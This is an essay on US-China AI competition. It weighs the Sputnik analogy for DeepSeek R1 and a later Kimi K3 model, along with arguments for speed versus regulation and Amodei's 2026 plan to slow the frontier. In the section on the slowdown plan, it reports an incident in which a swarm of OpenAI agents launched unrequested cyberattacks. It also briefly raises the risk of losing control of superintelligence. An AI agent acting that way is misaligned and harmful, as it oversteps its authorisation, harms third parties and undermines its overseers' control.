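Zhiding Yu, a researcher at Nvidia, worried that the alarm over DeepSeek would make Chinese researchers less willing to work in America. A Chinese intern on his team had joined DeepSeek in 2023. Yu warned that if Americans created hostility towards Chinese researchers, "we will shoot ourselves in the foot", which suggests that such hostility could make the United States lose the competition.

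### What Washington did

The administration had begun to act before Andreessen wrote his post, and few of its later measures mention DeepSeek.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Does it mention DeepSeek? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announce Stargate at the White House | No |
| 23 January | Trump signs an executive order on American AI leadership | No |
| 26 January | Andreessen posts about a Sputnik moment | Yes |
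| 27 January | Trump calls DeepSeek a wake-up call | Yes |
| 28 January | Chuck Schumer speaks in the Senate | Yes |
| 11 February | Vice President Vance speaks in Paris | No |
| 22 May | The House passes a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | No |
| 1 July | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium | No |
| 23 July | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | No |

Stargate's backers planned to spend up to $500 billion over four years. Trump's order of 23 January made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, so work on the July 2025 plan was already under way when Andreessen posted. Trump had also revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's adviser on AI, then said that DeepSeek reinforced the decision to revoke it, according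 to FGS Global (2025).

Trump's reaction was fairly relaxed. DW reported that he told Republican members of Congress in Florida that R1 "should be a wake-up call for our industries", but he also described cheaper AI as a good thing. Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, was more alarmed. On 27 January Schumer (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told the Senate that the country would fall behind if Congress did not lead the way. The next day he opened a longer speech, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, with Sputnik and the space race, using the comparison to ask Congress to take a larger part in AI. Perault also used the comparison, but to ask for fewer rules on AI development.

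In Paris, Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The House moratorium would have given a16z and OpenAI much of the protection they wanted from state laws, but it never became law. The AI Action Plan was a more lasting success for them. It encouraged open models, promised faster permits for data centres, and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. It also compared the competition with China to the space race, without mentioning R1.

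Amodei got less of what he wanted. The plan called for stronger enforcement of export controls, but in December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20 that Amodei had wanted to ban. Schumer condemned the decision in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision*, arguing it would help China win the AI race.

### The political reaction to Kimi K3

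Sacks responded to Kimi K3 within a day of its release in July 2026. He had left his post as White House AI czar but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. K3 had ranked first in a public ranking of models that write the visible parts of websites, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sacks called this "concerning" and said America was "tying itself in knots", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He objected to bans on new data centres and to proposals that federal agencies approve models before release, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race."

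Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block advanced models that fail independent safety tests. Axios suggested that Sacks was responding to this proposal. Because it was only a proposal, it can't explain how Moonshot caught up. Sacks's argument works better as a warning about what such a rule would do. An American approval process couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing its models' weights. Sacks still wanted the government to address risks "in a targeted way".

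K3 may also have been less of a surprise than he suggested. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a preliminary estimate that put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests.

Vinod Khosla agreed with Sacks about regulation but also blamed the administration's immigration policy, which he said was "scaring away brilliant talent", TNW reported in *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race”*. Khosla often criticizes Trump, but he had sided with him on China that March, telling Gordon (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*, that "we are in a techno-economic war". His complaint about immigration resembles Yu's warning from January 2025, but Khosla wanted the US to fight that war.

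Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote, "Congress should investigate. Seriously." He pointed to a Goldman Sachs chart forecasting about $1 trillion of spending by American cloud companies in 2027, roughly eight times China's. TNW took him to mean that such spending is hard to justify if Chinese laboratories can come close to American results for far less. Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, thought K3 was bad for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for companies that sell power, chips and cloud computing, because cheaper models would increase demand for what those companies sell.

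## Does the Sputnik comparison support speed over restraint?

When Sacks warned in July 2026 about how to lose the AI race, he repeated an argument a16z and OpenAI had made about R1, that a strong Chinese model is a reason for the United States to move faster. Andreessen's comparison with Sputnik gives that argument a famous precedent. How well the precedent supports it depends on how similar the two events were and on what the United States did after Sputnik.

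### How closely R1 resembled Sputnik

Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, and the United States had nothing in orbit until almost four months later. R1 nearly matched a model that OpenAI was already selling. Kenan Malik (2025), a British columnist, argued in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* that R1 was not a technical advance on existing models, and that the analogy "reveals less about DeepSeek than about American neuroses". He thought people would have praised the model without panicking if an American university had built it.

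In *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts also found few meaningful parallels. He thought a real Sputnik moment would require China to surpass American capabilities, which could happen in two ways. Chinese companies might put cheap models to much better use across the economy, which Americans would notice only slowly. Or Chinese researchers might succeed with a different kind of AI, such as one inspired by the brain, while American companies spent everything on larger models. Kimi K3 didn't meet his test either, since it ranked behind two American models.

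The Soviet state built Sputnik, whereas DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund. This difference can make R1 seem either less important or more. In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, the American columnist Fareed Zakaria called the episode in some ways "a much bigger deal than Sputnik". He argued that few people in 1957 thought the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than the American one, but DeepSeek was a private company that had succeeded cheaply in the most important technology of the future. This is a fair objection to dismissing the comparison as hysteria. It also makes the right response less obvious, because a national programme can counter another national programme more easily than it can counter a whole competitive industry.

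The analogy is weakest because DeepSeek published R1. American engineers couldn't take the Soviet rocket apart, but they could download R1 the day it came out. Roberts expected Western companies to build on DeepSeek's techniques with more computing power than DeepSeek had. A free Chinese model raises the danger of dependence, which is why Rampell called the analogy imprecise and thought it too mild. That danger is a reason to offer people a good American open model, but not obviously a reason to advance the most powerful models faster.

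### The missile gap and the public money

Sputnik also led Americans to believe, wrongly, that they were falling behind in long-range missiles. If the Soviet Union could launch a satellite, it could presumably build such missiles in quantity, and in late 1957 American intelligence agencies projected that it might have hundreds by the early 1960s. Politicians called the supposed American shortfall the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In September 1961, using spy satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy's government still went ahead with a large expansion of the American missile force.

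The Soviet rocket and R1 were both real achievements, but Americans in 1957 made the mistake of inferring a rival's total strength from one demonstration. In January 2025 they could test R1, but they couldn't count DeepSeek's chips or see what other Chinese labs were working on. In *DeepSeek*, Froman's (2025) collection of foreign policy experts' views, Rush Doshi warned at the time that much remained unknown and that it was premature to weaken export controls.

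The missile gap shows that such an alarm can be wrong, but it doesn't show that this one was. The response to Sputnik counts more directly against the case for fewer rules, because Washington responded by spending public money and didn't win the space race by deregulating rocket companies.

a16z has a reply, which is that it asked for public money too. On 17 March 2025, Perault (2025) proposed in *A Policy Blueprint for US Investment in AI Talent and Infrastructure* that the government give startups vouchers for computing time, offer prizes for solving hard technical problems, pay for university research, modernise apprenticeships and expand the power grid. He cited the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and DARPA as proof that federal spending produces breakthroughs. So it would be unfair to say that a16z borrowed the alarm of 1957 and forgot the response. But Perault presented this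 spending as an additional pillar beside the firm's opposition to rules on developing models, and the history of Sputnik supports only the spending. Much of the help would also go to AI startups, the kind of company a16z invests in.

### The argument without the analogy

The case for speed can do without Sputnik. Assembled from what a16z, OpenAI and Sacks wrote, it has four premises:

1. R1 showed that the American lead was small.
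2. American rules were slowing American developers.
3. Going faster would secure a lasting lead.
4. China would not match American restraint.

The claim that the American lead is small is the easiest to defend. R1 was only months behind the best reasoning model that Americans could buy. Michael Horowitz, another of the experts in Froman's collection, thought that American companies were still ahead but that being first might give them only a limited advantage, because DeepSeek could build on open models and on the outputs of closed ones. OpenAI had already announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1, in December 2024, so the lead was longer than a comparison with o1 suggests, though still a matter of months.

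People who wanted restraint accepted this premise but drew a different conclusion. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, told the Guardian on 29 January 2025, the day he published an international report on AI safety, that R1 meant a closer race, which is usually bad for safety. He argued that a developer that believes it is far ahead can be careful, while one that sees a rival at its own level will hurry and may pay less attention to safety. He therefore did not think a small lead justified moving faster.

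### The rules in force in January 2025

Sacks stated the claim about rules most clearly. On 27 January, he defended the repeal of Biden's executive order, writing that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

The order had done little to hinder anyone. Its reporting rules for the largest models applied only above 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, several times the outside estimates of what GPT-4 had used. Neither the order nor any American law in force that month required developers to get permission to train or release a model. In September 2024, California's governor had vetoed a bill on the safety of the largest models. Colorado had passed a law on AI used in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, but it would not take effect until 2026.

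The premise is stronger as a prediction. Companies plan years ahead, and the hundreds of state bills that Lehane counted could reasonably worry a startup without a legal department. Slow permits for power lines and data centres were also a real constraint. Faster permits would speed up AI development, and they wouldn't prevent a country from testing its models.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country must give up oversight to keep up. He argues that good rules can make companies faster because companies then know in advance what regulators want. For example, when Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, the average time to authorisation fell by 40%.

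Most of this evidence comes from finance, cars and medicines, and the firms in the British scheme may already have been unusually promising. Abiri also concedes that bad rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. Perault has a very similar worry about startups. The evidence shows that regulation doesn't have to slow an industry down, but it doesn't show what any particular AI law would do.

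Sacks's comparison with China weakens his argument more. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required security assessments and registration for many public generative AI services. The search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. DeepSeek caught up from a country with more binding rules on generative AI than the United States had. Chinese companies did not escape the burden that Sacks says American ones carried, even though Beijing softened its draft rules to help them and cares more about political content than about dangerous capabilities.

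### Whether a lead would last

Speed is worth more if it produces a lead that rivals can't quickly erase. Abiri thinks it doesn't, citing Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing power throughout, and in 2024 it attracted almost twelve times as much private investment. Abiri attributes the convergence to cheaper training, published models and researchers taking their knowledge to new jobs.

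The MMLU figures somewhat exaggerate how much the gap between models has narrowed. Once two models score near the maximum on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, however much they differ on harder tasks.

Estimates in months are easier to interpret. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That October, shortly before K3.1 Pro came out, the research group Epoch AI (2026) had found a longer gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Both figures compare open models with closed ones, and American laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released, so neither figure is exactly a gap between countries.

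Still, R1 trailed o1-preview by about four months. After almost two more years of heavy American investment, under a government that favoured speed, the American lead in public models looks no longer than it did then. Supporters of speed can reply that the United States would have fallen behind without that investment, or that a three-month lead matters more now because models improve faster. Either may be right, but the United States hasn't secured a lasting lead if it needs this much investment to stay three months ahead.

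Amodei's argument about chips is the best answer to Abiri because it holds even if the lead is temporary. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that China was "several years behind the U.S." in producing frontier chips in quantity and that the critical period for AI would very likely fall within those years. Roberts had also thought it was too early to call the controls a failure, because DeepSeek's founder described access to chips as the company's biggest challenge.

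Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. The dispute therefore depends on whether AI will have such a period, which nobody has shown. If it does, the advantage Amodei describes comes from keeping chips out of China, and freeing American developers from safety rules would do little to protect it.

### Whether China would hold back too

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of China racing to dominate the world by building superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human, was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and largely agree. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they find that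 China's public statements and behavior don't obviously suggest it wants to reach superintelligence first. They add that the American government can hardly be racing consistently either if it lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

The qualification "in public" matters because Beijing makes its decisions in private. China does compete in AI more broadly. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and describes China as wary of any international framework that might contain its progress. A country that isn't racing for superintelligence could also still refuse to slow down when its rival does. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence undermines the claim that China is already committed to such a race, but it is much less informative about whether China would keep an agreement.

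Talks between the two governments in the autumn of 2026 offer limited evidence on that. After Xi met Trump in Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the next exchange was due in November. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Xi said the technology must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

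Neither government promised to slow anything down. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. The talks show that Beijing is willing to discuss the dangers, which is a much smaller step than accepting limits that the other side can verify.

Amodei had by then changed his mind about the pace. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. His plan has three steps:

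- each leading company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Competition with China limits this plan. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks democracies can delay only for as long as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. A three-month lead would allow a delay of about three months. A longer delay would require either an agreement with China or a larger lead, which is why Amodei wanted the United States to negotiate with China on safety and keep its export controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In that November essay he still called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

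Critics attacked Anthropic's slowdown plan from opposite directions. Leavy (2026) objected to slowing down in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepted that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without explaining it. He argued that a country with a better model still needs factories, minerals and engineers to build drones. He also warned that an overwhelming American lead might tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan while it thought it still could.

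The case for speed also rests on the unstated assumption that the winner could control what it built. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI differs in this way from earlier arms races. A country that won the nuclear race could control its bombs, but one that rushed to superintelligence might lose control of it, and then it would matter little who got there first. The likelihood of this is disputed, but anyone who thinks it even moderately likely has a reason to slow down, even if every claim about China is true.

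### Who gains from each position

Abiri and Rendall et al. both point out that technology companies benefit from talk of a race. a16z's stakes in AI startups are a good reason to check its claims, but they don't show that the claims are false. The claim of a narrow lead holds up well, but Rampell's claim that Biden's order had limited that lead does not.

The same suspicion applies to people who want to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead commercially and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed limits on the pace of AI development. A leading company might well want everyone to slow down together. But the proposal has also set Anthropic back, since it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Karpf concluded that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, and that conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's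 motives.

### Whether R1 changed the course

R1 prompted OpenAI to bring some releases forward, but otherwise it mainly gave people who already wanted speed a vivid example, since most of the American policies and investment plans that followed it were already under way. Its influence in China is harder to judge. Adam Segal, another contributor to Froman's collection, reported a surge of national pride but said nobody there thought the competition was over. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could push China into one. If it did, R1 would have mattered more than its effects in the United States suggest.

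The events of 2026 make it harder to argue that a close rival must lead to more speed. Kimi K3 came as close to the American frontier as R1 had, and Sacks responded in much the same way. Yet within two months Amodei, alarmed by the behaviour of American models, was calling for a slower pace, and Karpf reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both reacted favourably. In November, Amodei wrote that the White House had since recommended outside evaluators of the kind he wanted. Trump did not change his mind on the main point. In September he was still declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote.
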